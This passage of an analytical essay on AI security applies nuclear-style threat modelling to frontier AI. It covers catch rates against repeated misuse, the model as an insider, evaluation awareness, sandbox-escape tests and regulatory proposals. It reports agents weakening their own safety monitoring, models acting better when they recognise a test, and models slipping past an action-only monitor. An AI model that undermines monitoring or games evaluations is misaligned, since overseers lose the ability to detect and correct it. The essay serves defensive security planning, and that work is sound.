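A safeguard that catches 90% of attempts therefore stops only 12% of these users. The result depends heavily on what happens after a catch:

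| Response to each catch | Catches before the user has to stop | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request only | 20 | 88% |
| Ban the account, but the user can open four more | 5 | 41% |
| Ban the user for good | 1 | 10% |

Improving the safeguard to catch 95% of tries, while still only blocking them, would lower the first figure to 64%. Limiting the user to five accounts achieves more, even with the weaker safeguard. Detection protects only if the response ends the campaign, or at least makes each new try slower or harder. If getting a new account took three days, a user who could get unlimited accounts would lose an average of 27 days to bans before the first success.

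In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent. A safeguard that catches one request will probably catch a similar one, which helps the defender, but users can learn from each refusal. A plan that needs dozens of useful answers is also harder to complete than one that needs a single answer.

### The model as an insider

A model that does something harmful at work is more like an insider than an intruder, because people have given it access. An assessor can ask whether it has the three advantages an employee may have: access to code and accounts, authority to change settings or direct other AI systems, and knowledge of how the monitoring works. The assessor can then cross out the safeguards the model could defeat, as for a human insider. A second copy of the same model may have the same blind spots, so its check of the first copy's work shouldn't count as independent.

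An AI system can cause harm without a hostile plan. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant could show restricted information to employees who aren't allowed to see it. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said the behavior might be benign persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The monitoring was weaker whatever the cause, so an assessor has to treat a monitor that the model can change as one that may be missing.

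An AI model's capabilities are harder to bound than a human intruder's. A DBT can specify the number of intruders and the tools they carry, and testers can then time a similar team breaching a door. A developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. If the model fails a test, the testers may only have prompted it poorly, and the next version may succeed. Many copies of a model can also work at once, quickly and without getting tired, so assumptions about a human insider's time and attention don't apply.

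Defenders have one advantage in software, where delay is easy to add. If an agent could delete a database in two seconds and a person needed ten minutes to review an alarm, any response would come too late. But the developer can hold every deletion until somebody approves it, which gives the reviewer as much time as necessary. This slows work, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may start approving everything, as guards at Y-12 came to dismiss alarms.

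Testing is weaker if the model can recognize a test. Like guards who expect a mock attack, a model that expects a test may do better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 90% of tests. It will misbehave in 0.5% of tests. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 tests is 61%, compared with 0.6% if the model couldn't tell tests from real work. Running more tests of the same kind would still give an estimate of the real misbehavior rate that is ten times too low.

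Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. They justified this in 2025 by arguing that a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause a disaster, and that models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first argument still seems reasonable for misuse by novices, but it doesn't support the assumption when the model itself is the attacker.

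The second reason is weaker now. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have behaved differently as a result, but a developer can no longer assume that the model doesn't suspect a test, and has to look for evidence that the suspicion doesn't affect how it behaves.

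The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed test environments. Recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. These tests are similar to mock attacks, with the model playing the attacker. They measure what the model could do if it tried, so testers don't need to catch it misbehaving by choice. The results still depend on the model making a real effort.

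### Is AI like nuclear material?

Supporters of the nuclear comparison want governments to define the dangers of AI and check that companies protect against them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would treat AI the way the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, based partly on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, and each level would have required safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants.

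The strongest argument for this comes from Mitch and colleagues, who observe that a company has too little reason to prevent a security failure that would hurt the public more than the company. This applies to AI developers as much as to reactor owners, and a developer racing its competitors has a further reason to delay security measures.

The same study also gives the case against. Unlike nuclear energy, AI has little precedent showing how a private company's security lapse could cause great harm, so the right level of protection depends on how people judge an uncertain risk. Some reject the premise, including Meta's chief AI scientist, who called fears of AI as a threat to society "preposterously ridiculous". Strict rules could also shut out small companies and help foreign competitors that don't have to follow them.

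AI models also differ physically from nuclear material. Regulators can weigh plutonium, but there is no comparable unit for a model. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count but only roughly indicates what it can do. Some developers also publish their model weights for anyone to download, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they then lose control of them. Guarding a closed model makes less sense if an equally capable one is freely available.

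These objections are good reasons not to copy nuclear rules wholesale. They matter less for the method, because a developer can define the attacker it plans for and test its defenses without believing that its model is as dangerous as a bomb. A bank could use the same method. The size of the danger determines how strong an attacker to assume and how much to spend on defense.

### What a developer could write down now

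The first entry would specify an attacker for each of the three problems. For weight theft, it might be ten professionals with $1 million and several months, helped by one engineer who has access to the weights. Specifying attackers is already partly done, since RAND gave developers common categories and some frameworks list the groups they are meant to stop. A shared minimum that a government sets and enforces is still a proposal.

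The next step is to make a route map that lists every known way to the weights, the safeguards on each, and what those safeguards share. RAND's methods are a starting point. The map should have a date and an owner, because a new tool can quickly make it wrong. Security teams routinely model threats, but using such a map to calculate the weakest route, as nuclear analysts do, is a proposal rather than an established practice. The result would be rough, but it could show that the safeguards on two routes depend on the same administrator.

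Developers need to measure response time from the first alert until the attacker can do no more, including the hours spent deciding whether the alert is real. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday might show that nobody on duty has the authority to take a model offline. Clymer and colleagues suggest such drills, and their one-month figure is a placeholder for the response time a real developer can demonstrate. Publishing measured response times for AI safeguards is still only a proposal.

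Independent testing is furthest along. The AI Security Institute already tests developers' safeguards, and reviewers have rated OpenAI and Anthropic against RAND's security levels. Compulsory government penetration tests and resident examiners are only proposals. As with mock attacks on nuclear plants, it matters who chooses the scenario and who pays the attackers. Testers should also report how long they needed and how often they were caught, because a developer needs both numbers to work out whether it would have responded in time.
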